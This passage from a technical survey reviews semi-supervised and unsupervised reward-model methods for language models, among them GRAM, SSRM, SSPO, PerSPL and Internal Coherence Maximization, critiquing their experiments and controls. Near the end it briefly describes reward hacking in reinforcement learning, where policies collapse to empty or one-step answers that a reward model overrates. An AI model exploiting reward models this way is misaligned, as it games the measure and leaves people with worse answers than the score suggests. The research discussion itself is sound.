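The simplest approach is to train a language model on the text of the outputs before it sees any labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. On comparison data for ChatGPT's reward model, the strong model usually closed only about a tenth of the accuracy gap between its weak supervisor and a strong model trained on the true labels. When they first fine-tuned the strong model on the text of the comparisons, without the labels, it closed roughly another 10 to 20% of the gap. The text alone does not show which response people preferred, so the fine-tuning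 most likely helped by making the relevant features easier to use.

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, turned this idea into a general method. Their reward model is generative, meaning that it reads a prompt and two responses and writes "A" or "B" to indicate the better one. Training has two stages:

1. Give the model a prompt and train it to write both responses, one after the other. This stage uses no labels.
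2. Give it the prompt and both responses, and train it to write the letter of the preferred one.

The loss in the first stage is $-\log \pi(y, y' \mid x)$, the negative log-probability of the two responses given the prompt. This loss doesn't include a reward, so the first stage cannot make one reward function more compatible with the outputs than another. It can help only by changing the network's weights before the second stage. In terms of McNamara and colleagues' distinction, the outputs supply new features instead of ruling out functions from a fixed class.

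The second stage also uses label smoothing, which trains the model to give the preferred letter a probability of 90% instead of 100%. If $d$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong letters, the loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(d) + 0.1\,d.$$

Without the last term, a larger $d$ always lowers the loss. The last term puts the minimum at $d = \ln 9$, or about 2.2, so enlarging all the scores no longer keeps lowering the loss. Label smoothing therefore fixes the scale of the scores on labelled pairs.

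Wang and colleagues trained two Llama models on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large mixed collection, and hid the labels during the first stage. The table shows percentage accuracy for models trained on the same labels. HHH-Alignment tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback, 8B | RewardBench, 8B | HHH-Alignment, 8B | RewardBench, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
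| Standard scoring model | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 | 72.8 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 78.8 |
| Generative, label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 83.6 |

GRAM beats the standard model by 11.0 points on RewardBench, but more than half of this gain comes from switching to a generative model. The fairest comparison is with the generative model that also uses label smoothing. In that comparison, the unlabelled stage adds 4.4 points for the larger model and 4.6 for the smaller one.

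With 400,000 labels, this is hardly a test of scarce labels. A second experiment comes closer. Wang and colleagues trained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs and then on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, varying only the source of the unlabelled pairs:

| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% |
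| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Pairs from other tasks produced 10.9 of the 18.2 points gained. These pairs contain no summaries, so they give no information about how summaries are distributed and could not have ruled out reward functions that way. Training on them could still have helped the network learn to read and compare two responses. The other 7.3 points depended on having summaries among the outputs, but better features for summaries could explain those too.

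GRAM also reached 75.6% on summaries with 3,000 labelled summary pairs, against 77.8% for a model trained on 92,000. However, this version of GRAM had already trained on general-purpose preference labels, so the 3,000 counts only the extra labels used for the new task.

In another test, reward models picked the best of up to 244 responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model, trained on different preference data, scored the picks. The baselines' scores began to fall once they chose from more than about 54 responses, a sign that they were picking responses they overrated. GRAM reduced this problem. We would expect this result if unlabelled outputs had ruled out wrong reward functions, but also if the model had learned better features.

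### Adding written reasons

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, extended the approach to a reward model that writes out its reasons before answering. They also let the model label some of its own training data:

1. Train a "preference-proving" model on about 40,500 labelled pairs that come with written reasons. It receives a pair and a label, and writes an argument for that label.
2. Use it to write reasons for a million labelled pairs that have none, and train the first version of GRAM-R² on them.
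3. Have GRAM-R² assign pseudo-labels to half a million unlabelled pairs. Take a majority vote over several runs and discard labels with low confidence.
4. Have the preference-proving model write reasons for the pseudo-labels that are left, filter out malformed reasons and retrain GRAM-R².
5. Repeat the last two steps with new pairs, for three rounds in total.

The preference-proving model writes an argument for whichever label it receives, so it also writes plausible arguments for wrong pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues choose among candidate arguments by comparing each one's log-probability with and without the pair and label as context. For example, an argument with a log-probability of −40 with this context and −100 without it scores $-40/100$, or −0.4. It is chosen over a more generic argument with log-probabilities of −45 and −60, which scores −0.75. The rule favours arguments that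 are specific to the pair, but it does not check whether they are true.

On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the 8-billion-parameter version got 85.7% right, compared with 79.2% for a standard generative model trained on the same labels. At 3 billion parameters, the figures were 83.8% and 77.1%. The standard model lacks both the written reasons and the unlabelled pairs, so these gains combine the effects of the two.

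The results by category suggest that reasoning accounted for much of the gain. For the larger model, accuracy rose by 8.7 points on mathematics but only 1.2 on chat. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 83.7% on reasoning questions but stayed at about 91% on knowledge questions. People comparing two solutions to a maths problem nearly always want the correct one, and the hard part is identifying it. GRAM-R² therefore probably became better at checking answers, and the unlabelled outputs may not have narrowed down what people want.

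### Pseudo-labels for pairs

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used self-training for reward models in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, before Wang and colleagues described GRAM-R² as, to their knowledge, the first work to do so. The earlier method, SSRM, is much like SURF and also assumes that the intended reward separates most pairs clearly. In each of three rounds, it keeps pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 80%, adds them to the labelled pairs and retrains the model.

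He and colleagues used about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets for the two larger models and hid most of the labels. The third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so they gave it no new labels and used about 990,000 pairs from another dataset. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench:

| Model | Labels used | Before self-training | After three rounds | With all labels |
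|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM, 0.4B | None added | 58.0% | 70.1% | Not tested |

Self-training recovered about three quarters of the benefit of the missing labels for Gemma and nearly nine tenths for Llama. These gains are large, but some of them may come from extra training on the labelled pairs, since each round continues from the previous model and trains on those pairs again. The model before self-training has not had these extra passes, and the benchmark comparison has no control that repeats the labelled pairs equally often without pseudo-labels.

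Results on RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category hint at which reward functions the models learned. Chat Hard questions tend to favour simpler responses, while the ordinary chat questions tend to favour longer ones, so a reward for length would do well on ordinary chat and badly on Chat Hard. Training Llama on the 43,750 labels raised its accuracy on ordinary chat from 45% to 96% but lowered it on Chat Hard from 53% to 41%. Two rounds of self-training then raised Chat Hard accuracy to 64% without lowering accuracy on ordinary chat, but Chat Hard accuracy fell to 59% in the third round.

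If a bias towards length caused the initial drop, self-training corrected much of that bias without any new labels. This is SSRM's best evidence that unlabelled outputs can rule out a wrong reward. Self-training did not improve the other two models on Chat Hard, where PairRM's accuracy fell from 53% to 43% and Gemma's stayed at about 36%. Even with all the labels, Gemma reached only 37.5%, which He and colleagues attribute to the small model's limited capacity.

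The number of unlabelled pairs that passed the confidence test also grew, from about 135,000 of Gemma's 525,000 in the first round to about 231,000 in the second. He and colleagues interpret this as the model growing more confident and so being able to learn from more data. But training a model on its own predictions tends to raise its confidence whether or not those predictions are right, which is the scale problem of confidence criteria again. Gemma's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 52% to 41% in the first round and then rose to 68% in the second, so confidence and accuracy did not always rise together.

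### A threshold for single responses

Many existing datasets contain only one response per prompt, so there is no pair to label. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, label these responses individually as "winning" or "losing". Their method, SSPO, trains the language model directly and uses its own probabilities as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

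where $|y|$ is the length of the response and $\beta$ is a constant. This reward comes from SimPO, a relative of Direct Preference Optimization that needs no reference model. A response scores highly if the model gives its words a high average log-probability.

SSPO estimates how the scores of preferred and rejected responses are distributed in the labelled pairs. It then picks the threshold $\delta$ that would misclassify the fewest of these responses, given an assumed share of winning responses. It pseudo-labels each unlabelled response as "winning" if its score is above $\delta$ and "losing" if it is below, and training raises the scores of winning responses and lowers those of losing ones. The labelled pairs have nearly all the weight at first, and the unlabelled responses gain weight as training continues.

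Lee and colleagues support this rule with a theorem. Suppose there are $n$ labelled pairs, and the scores of losing and winning responses are independent draws from two distributions with means $\mu_l < \mu_w$. Both distributions must be sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme scores are at least as rare as under a bell curve with spread $\sigma_l$ or $\sigma_w$. If we can choose non-negative distances $t_1$ and $t_2$ such that

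$$n\left(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2} + e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\right) \le \alpha,$$

then, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the threshold $\delta^* = \mu_l + t_1 = \mu_w - t_2$ has every losing response in the labelled pairs on one side and every winning response on the other. The proof bounds the chance that any one response strays too far from its mean and adds up these chances.

With 100 labelled pairs, a spread of 1 in both groups and means 8 points apart, the threshold halfway between the means is 4 points from each, so the theorem bounds the chance of failure at $200\,e^{-8}$, or about 0.07. If the means are only 4 points apart, the bound is $200\,e^{-2}$, or about 27. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee in this case.

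| Distance between means | Labelled pairs | Bound on failure | Share of responses on the wrong side, under bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.003% |
| 8 | 611 | 0.41 | 0.003% |
| 4 | 100 | 27 | 2.3% |

The last row shows that the theorem requires more than pseudo-labelling does. Under bell curves, a threshold between means 4 points apart puts nearly 98% of responses on the correct side, which would be excellent for pseudo-labels. The theorem fails here because it requires all 200 responses to be on the correct side, and the chance of that is about 1%. Each extra labelled pair weakens the guarantee because it adds two more responses that could fall on the wrong side. With 611 pairs, the size of the smaller UltraFeedback sample on which Lee and colleagues trained language models, the means must be about 7.5 points apart before the bound falls below 1.

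The theorem also covers only the labelled responses. Extending it to unlabelled responses requires assuming that winning and losing scores have the same distributions in both groups. Suppose the mean winning and losing scores are 8 points apart among the labelled responses, but the unlabelled scores are all shifted up by 4 points. The unlabelled losing scores then centre on the threshold, and about half of those responses are labelled "winning". More labelled pairs would locate the threshold more precisely but would not correct this error.

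Such a shift is plausible in SSPO's main experiments. The unlabelled responses came from UltraChat, a dataset made for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. The models had already been fine-tuned on UltraChat, which would have raised the probability they assign to responses like these. SSPO's reward is computed from these probabilities, so the responses may be scored as winners because the models were trained on similar ones.

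SSPO has no confidence filter either, so every unlabelled response gets a label. The responses closest to the threshold, whose labels are least certain, have the strongest influence. In SSPO's formula, the influence of a "winning" response is proportional to $\sigma(\delta - r)$, which shrinks as the score $r$ rises above the threshold $\delta$. SURF's most confident pseudo-labels likewise have only a weak influence. The formula contradicts Lee and colleagues' statement that responses far above the threshold give the model a strong signal.

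### How much SSPO's labels add

Lee and colleagues trained Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with either 611 or 6,113 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, plus 20,786 unlabelled responses. They measured performance with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's responses, and used a version of the win rate that corrects for length. They also ran a valuable control that trains the model to imitate every unlabelled response, as if all of them were good. The results for Mistral were:

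| Method | 611 labels | 6,113 labels |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, labels only | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| Direct Preference Optimization, labels only | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| SimPO, plus imitating every unlabelled response | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| Direct Preference Optimization, plus imitating every unlabelled response | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

With 611 labels, SSPO doubles SimPO's win rate, a gain of 13.5 points. Imitation alone accounts for 11.9 of those points, and sorting the responses into winners and losers adds the other 1.6. With 6,113 labels, sorting adds 2.7 points. SSPO's advantage over Direct Preference Optimization plus imitation is half a point or less. The comparison has no margins of error, so differences this small may be due to chance.

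Copying UltraChat's responses raises a model's win rate, which explains most of SSPO's gain more simply than Lee and colleagues' conclusion that SSPO extracts hidden preferences from the unlabelled data. In one of their examples, a baseline model explained how to sew on a button in two short sentences, while the model trained with SSPO gave numbered steps like those in a similar UltraChat response. The SSPO model may well have learned a better style, but the control shows that it could have done so without any information about which unlabelled responses were good.

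The advantage also varied between models. For Llama 3 with 611 labels, SSPO's win rate was 14.8%, about the same as SSRM's 14.9% and SimPO's 14.3%. With 6,113 labels, it reached 20.7%, four percentage points above the best baseline. On Mistral with 6,113 labels, changing the assumed share of winning responses from 50% to 10% or 90% lowered SSPO's win rate from 30.0% to about 26%. Replacing the gradual shift between labelled and unlabelled data with a fixed mix lowered it from 30.0% to 29.3% or 27.5%, depending on the mix.

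A toy experiment with a known reward gives better evidence that unlabelled outputs can rule out wrong reward functions. Lee and colleagues showed GPT-2 lists of ten random words and treated the shortest word as a better answer than the longest. With 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSPO got 84.1% of test pairs right after 10 labels and 96.0% after 100. The best method without unlabelled data got 76.2% and 84.6%. The task suits SSPO unusually well because the candidate answers form two groups, short words and long words, and the right reward separates exactly these two.

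Another result from the toy experiment shows why such gains need careful controls. When Lee and colleagues reversed half of the 10 labels, SSPO still got 75.7% right. Half-reversed labels fit "shorter is better" and "longer is better" equally well, so SSPO must have picked up the correct direction from something else. GPT-2 may already have favoured the shorter words, or the data used to choose settings may have contained the answer. With 100 labels, half of them reversed, accuracy fell to 56.3%.

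### Making scores comparable across prompts

Applying one threshold to single responses means comparing scores across prompts, but the Bradley–Terry model doesn't determine how those scores compare. *PerSPL* addresses this problem with the example of a reward model that gives two responses to one prompt scores of 101 and 100, and two responses to another prompt scores of 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but a threshold of 50 would label both responses to the first prompt as good and both responses to the second as bad.

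PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{r^+ + r^-}{2}\right)^2\right],$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. In the example, perfect centring turns both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of zero then sorts all four responses correctly. In general, the expected loss when comparing a preferred response with a rejected one from another prompt is at most the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a quarter of the variance of the pair averages. If those averages have a standard deviation of 2, the extra term is 1, and if centring reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, it falls to 0.01.

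Centring makes the scores comparable by assuming that responses to every prompt are equally good on average. If one medical question has two dangerous answers and another has two excellent ones, the less dangerous answer and the better of the excellent ones will both score above zero. A pseudo-label of "good" therefore means only that a response is better than a typical alternative for the same prompt, which doesn't establish that it is acceptable.

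PerSPL then uses each user's calibration to convert a score into the probability that the response is preferred, so the same unlabelled response can get the pseudo-label "good" for one user and "bad" for another. The method ignores responses whose probability is too close to 50%.

The experiments used four datasets. On Chatbot Arena, for example, each user in the main training set supplied 25 comparisons, and PerSPL averaged 82.0% over these users and users added later. LoRe, a personalised reward model with the same scoring layer, averaged 79.8% without using unlabelled responses. That comparison does not isolate the unlabelled responses, because the training procedures differ in other ways. A separate experiment does, by switching centring and unlabelled training on and off independently. It used HelpSteer2, with 50 labels for each of 50 simulated users and two levels of diversity between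 them, and Reddit posts with summaries, with 100 or 150 labels for each of 20 real users. The table shows accuracy in per cent for these users:

| Dataset | Labels only | Labels and centring | Labels and unlabelled responses | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, less diverse users | 70.9 | 70.9 | 66.5 | 71.6 |
| HelpSteer2, more diverse users | 65.4 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Reddit, 100 labels each | 69.5 | 69.4 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
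| Reddit, 150 labels each | 69.0 | 69.1 | 62.5 | 70.9 |

The unlabelled responses lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. The 95% interval for each gain excludes zero. Centring alone made almost no difference, as expected, because shifting both scores in a pair equally does not change which is higher.

These gains are much smaller than those in the other studies, but they are better evidence that unlabelled outputs can narrow the set of reward functions. PerSPL computes its scores from the fixed embeddings of an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so the unlabelled responses could not have improved the embeddings. Better calibration does not explain the gains either, because it cannot by itself change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. PerSPL's reward model also restarts from random weights in each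 round, so unlike SSRM's, it does not accumulate extra passes over the labels. The pseudo-labels must therefore have changed how the model combines the embeddings into a score, and the new combinations agreed with users slightly more often.

The gain largely disappeared for users who were not in the main training set. For them, PerSPL keeps the shared part of the scoring layer fixed and adjusts only a few weights per user. With centring, unlabelled responses raised accuracy for these users by 0.0 to 0.6 points, and only one of the four intervals excluded zero. The reward model that produced the embeddings was also trained on separate preference data, so the method relies on more preference data than the few labels from each user.

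The evidence on how centring works is also mixed. On HelpSteer2, centring made the most confident tenth of candidate pseudo-labels 2.2 points more accurate. On Reddit, a similar measure fell by 1.2 points (interval about −4.9 to 2.5), even though the unlabelled responses helped more there.

On the more diverse version of HelpSteer2, lowering PerSPL's confidence threshold from 60% to 50%, which accepts practically every pseudo-label, reduced accuracy by only 0.19 points. All the thresholds from 50% to 90% gave results within 0.3 points of one another. He and colleagues consider a threshold crucial because they expect training on all the pseudo-labels to leave the model no better than before, but PerSPL's results do not support this as a general rule.

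The source of the outputs mattered more. One test used PersonalLLM, a dataset with simulated users, and a fifth of the labels were wrong. A model trained on these labels with centring got 81.5% right. Adding unlabelled responses from the six language models that wrote the labelled responses raised this by 3.2 points. The gain was 0.7 points when the unlabelled responses came only from two other models, Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo. As with GRAM's summaries, unlabelled outputs helped most when they resembled the responses in the labelled pairs.

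## Experiments on language models with no preference labels

Without labelled pairs, every reward function is consistent with the data, and only an added assumption can narrow the set. Some studies assume that the intended labels form a pattern that a language model trained only to predict text can easily continue. Others construct their own comparisons and use a fixed rule to decide which option is preferred.

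### Scoring whole labellings for coherence

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to a pretrained model. For preference data, each example contains a prompt, two responses and the claim that the first response is more helpful and harmless than the second. ICM labels the claim "True" or "False".

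The first part of the score is called mutual predictability. Write $D$ for the examples $x_i$ with their provisional labels $y_i$, and $P_\theta$ for the pretrained model's probabilities. The model reads every labelled example except one, and then predicts the label of the one left out. ICM repeats this for each example and adds up the log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i,y_i)\}\big).$$

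The second part counts contradictions. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the labels on examples $i$ and $j$ cannot both be right, for example because they say that A is better than B and that B is better than A. Otherwise it is 0. The combined score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D), \qquad \mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

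Suppose three questions each have one correct and one wrong answer. One labelling marks the correct answer as preferred every time. A second labelling agrees on the first two questions but marks the wrong answer as preferred on the third. After seeing two examples in which the correct answer won, the model assigns an 80% chance to the correct answer winning again. After seeing one example in which the correct answer won and one in which the wrong answer won, that chance is 55%.

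| | Correct answer wins all three | Wrong answer wins the third |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first label | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the second label | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the third label | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −0.67 | −2.81 |
| Score with $\alpha = 50$ | −33.5 | −140.3 |

The odd label lowers the score in two ways, because it is hard to predict and it makes the other two harder to predict.

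A labelling in which the wrong answer wins every time is as regular as the first one. If the model predicts that pattern less well and gives each label a probability of 60%, the score is −76.6, so ICM still selects the labelling that favours correct answers. ICM can therefore choose between a concept and its reverse without a label, but only because the model already predicts one better than the other. An earlier method called CCS, which searches a model's internal activations for consistent answers, does not determine which of two opposite directions is correct. Wen and colleagues reported the better of the two, which favours CCS.

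The penalty for contradictions is weak. Suppose the data contain each of the three pairs in both orders, making six claims, and we label all six "True". These labels contradict each other but are easy to predict. With $\alpha$ at 50, if the model gives each label 95%, the score is −15.4 before the penalty. The double sum counts each of the three contradictions twice, which brings the score to −21.4. A sensible labelling with 80% for each of the six labels scores lower, at −66.9. One contradiction lowers the score by about as much as a fall from 52% to 50% in the probability of a single label.

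Wen and colleagues report that maximising $U$ alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly during the search. When they removed the consistency checks on preference data, the search almost always ended with every example having the same label.

### Searching for the best labelling

A set of 2,048 comparisons has $2^{2048}$ possible labellings, far too many to score. ICM looks for a good one as follows:

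1. Give random labels to eight examples and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Favour unlabelled examples with a logical link to labelled ones, such as the same pair in reverse order.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
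4. Accept the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, accept it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls as the search goes on.
5. Return to the second step.

The acceptance rule comes from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some worse solutions early on so that it does not get stuck. At the initial temperature of 10, ICM accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 with a probability of 61%. At a temperature of 1, the probability is below 1%.

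Starting with eight labels was a compromise between labelling nothing and labelling everything. With no starting labels, the model had too little context to understand the task and scored close to chance. Labelling everything at the start, either at random or with the model's unaided guesses, often trapped the search in a poor labelling. In a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, starting with eight wrong labels did only moderate harm because the search can revise its earlier choices.

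### From the winning labelling to a reward model

ICM scores whole labellings rather than reward functions. Balcan and Blum's guarantees do not apply to it because they require compatibility to be an average over single inputs, and in ICM each example's contribution depends on the labels of all the others.

After the search, Wen and colleagues train a reward model on the selected labelling as if people had supplied it. This narrows the set of reward functions only as much as human labels on the same pairs would, and leaves the same ambiguities.

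For preferences, they used 2,048 comparisons from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with pairs of responses, and tested on another 933. The correct answer on each test pair was the majority vote of four people. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on ICM's labels got 68.0% right. The same model got 65.5% with labels from crowd workers and 65.2% with labels from GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues report that ICM also matched training on gold labels, meaning the benchmark's best available answers. On two tasks with factual answers, the results were close:

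| Task | ICM labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K: is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The lead over crowd workers on Alpaca is less surprising given how the data was labelled. Only one person labelled each training pair, so the reward model learned from that person's mistakes and personal tastes. The test used a majority vote of four people, which averages some of those out. Labels that follow a single pattern also leave out individual quirks, so they may resemble a majority vote more than any one person's labels do.

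In another control, Wen and colleagues tested whether Llama simply tolerates wrong labels. They made a second set of labels as accurate as ICM's but with the errors placed at random. ICM's labels gave substantially better results, probably because their errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. If so, a reward model will learn that pattern too, and a mutual-predictability score cannot reveal the errors because they are easy to predict.

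ICM also depends on the intended concept already being salient to the pretrained model. It did no better than chance when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun.

### A Claude assistant trained without preference labels

In a larger test, Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They changed the procedure because the examples were too long to fit together in one prompt. The pretrained model first labelled all 5,000 pairs. Where two labels contradicted each other, the researchers kept the more confident one and changed the other to match. They then split the pairs into several parts, fine-tuned a copy of the model on all but one part, and used that copy to relabel the part left out. They repeated this for each of the other parts.

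This method keeps the idea that each label should be predictable from the others, but it never computes $U$ and starts from the model's own guesses instead of eight random labels. It is closer to SSRM's self-training than to the search that worked on Alpaca, so the Claude results are only indirect evidence for the original algorithm.

The reward model trained on these 5,000 machine-labelled pairs averaged 79% on RewardBench, 6 points higher than one trained on 512 human labels but lower than one trained on 5,000. On two difficult parts of the test, covering chat and mathematics, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The human labels therefore contained information that the machine labels, though coherent, did not. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, machine labels were slightly better than human labels even at 5,000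 pairs.

Wen and colleagues trained one assistant with the machine-labelled reward model and another with the human-labelled one, using 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning for each. A third reward model, the production one for Claude 4 Opus, then scored the assistants' responses to RewardBench prompts. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were of higher quality on tasks with clear right answers.

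The judge was another reward model from the same family, so a bias that both share could raise the unsupervised assistant's score without making its responses any better for people. Although the averages were equal, the reward model trained without human labels was less accurate than the other on RewardBench, which is the comparison that matters most here.

### Moral judgements

The phrase "helpful and harmless" appears many times in a pretrained model's training data. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral claims, where people disagree more about the answers. They used four open pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

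For every model, ICM's labels agreed with the crowd's on at least 81% of 2,024 everyday judgements from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models.

A second benchmark, ETHICS, divides moral questions by type. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models before and after ICM:

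| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After ICM | Mistral 7B, before | After ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65% | 86% | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarian comparison | 52% | 60% | 49% | 60% |

Each utilitarian question is about which of two events is more pleasant. Of the four kinds of question the study took from ETHICS, this one is the most like a preference label, and ICM did worst on it. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama improved only from 76% to 82%. The high scores on commonsense morality come from questions on which people largely agree, because ETHICS excludes ambiguous items. The study therefore shows that ICM can often recover a shared moral judgement, but it provides little evidence about questions on which people are divided.

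Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduces social bias. Their test, adapted from the earlier Delphi project, combines 38 statements of human rights with 213 identities, such as poor people or women, and measures how often a model fails to affirm the right. The failure rate was 12.0% for the pretrained models, 9.9% for their chatbot versions, and 4.1% for ICM.

This test favours ICM too much because the desired answer is always "True". A search that collapsed into labelling every example "True" would get a perfect score. Even without a full collapse, a prompt full of examples labelled "True" makes the same answer more likely for the next one. The lower failure rate could therefore reflect either less bias or a stronger tendency to answer "True". The data would help to separate these explanations if it also included false claims about rights.

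### Finding the first mistake in a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution rather than the whole response. Its labels are especially laborious to produce because somebody has to check every step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) replaces those labels with a coherence score similar to ICM's.

For a solution with $T$ steps, the method considers every possible position $j$ of the first mistake, plus the possibility that there is none. It inserts a plus sign after each step before $j$ and a minus sign after step $j$. A language model that has read this text gives a probability $p_t^+$ or $p_t^-$ to each sign, and the score of the position is

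$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

If the solution has no mistake, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all the steps. Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 after the three steps of a solution, provided that all the earlier signs are pluses:

| First mistake | Probability of the signs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | −0.46 |
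| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.054 | −2.92 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216 | −1.53 |

So far this is an ordinary model judgement, made one solution at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues' new step is to score several solutions jointly. They place about 13 marked solutions one after another in the same text, so the model reads the earlier solutions and their signs before it predicts the signs of a later one. If the earlier signs follow a recognisable standard of correctness, later signs that follow the same standard become more likely. This resembles mutual predictability, except that the model predicts each solution's signs without seeing the solutions that come after it.

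The process reward model then learns by reinforcement learning to propose positions that make the joint score high. An extra term in the objective rewards it for spreading its probability over several positions, which keeps it from settling on one answer too early. After training, it scores each solution by itself.

As with ICM, uniform answers can get spuriously high scores. The two problem cases were signs that placed a mistake in the first step of every solution and signs that marked no mistakes anywhere. Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty once more than about three quarters of the solutions in a batch fall into these two categories. The penalty assumes that the data is more varied than this, so it would count against the right signs on a batch of easy problems where 90% of the solutions are correct. In their experiments, changing the penalty's threshold made no significant difference.

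The method was tested on ProcessBench, where people have marked the first mistake, if any, in each solution. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. The baseline is the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judging each solution separately.

| Problems | Judging separately | Unsupervised process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
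| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The gains are large, though the model still located only about a third of the first mistakes in flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring for the improvement. But their model also trained on thousands of solutions from the PRM800K dataset, without its labels, and the baseline did not. A model trained on separately scored solutions would have been a cleaner comparison.

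In another test, ten process reward models each picked the best of eight solutions. The unsupervised one reached 60.1%, and a supervised one trained on the same solutions reached 60.0%. All ten results fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test barely separates good reward models from mediocre ones.

The difference was clearer in reinforcement learning. For one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with the supervised reward model collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, while training with the unsupervised one ran to the end without signs of reward hacking (finding outputs that the reward model overrates). Training a general-purpose model of the same size failed with both reward models. With the supervised one, the model produced empty or nearly empty responses after about 30 iterations, and with the unsupervised one, it learned after about 100 to write a single sensible step and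 stop.

These results, like GRAM-R²'s gains in mathematics, probably reflect better checking of answers rather than a narrower set of views about what people want.

### Text that really followed, ranked above text that did not

We can also get comparisons without labellers by making one side worse, or by pairing a prompt with text that does not belong to it. In both cases, the preference comes from the researchers' ordering rule, not from the reward model.

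Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, take mathematical text from the web and cut each passage into a beginning $p_i$ and a continuation $r_i$. In a batch of $B$ passages, they treat the true continuation of each beginning as the preferred response and the other $B-1$ continuations as rejected ones. The main part of the loss is the familiar Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all these comparisons:

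$$L = -\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\log\sigma\big(s(p_i,r_i)-s(p_i,r_j)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the score. A batch of 32 passages gives $32 \times 31 = 992$ comparisons. A second term penalises the square of every score. PerSPL's centring term only pulls the average of each pair towards zero, whereas this one also limits the gap between the two scores, and so the scale of the reward.

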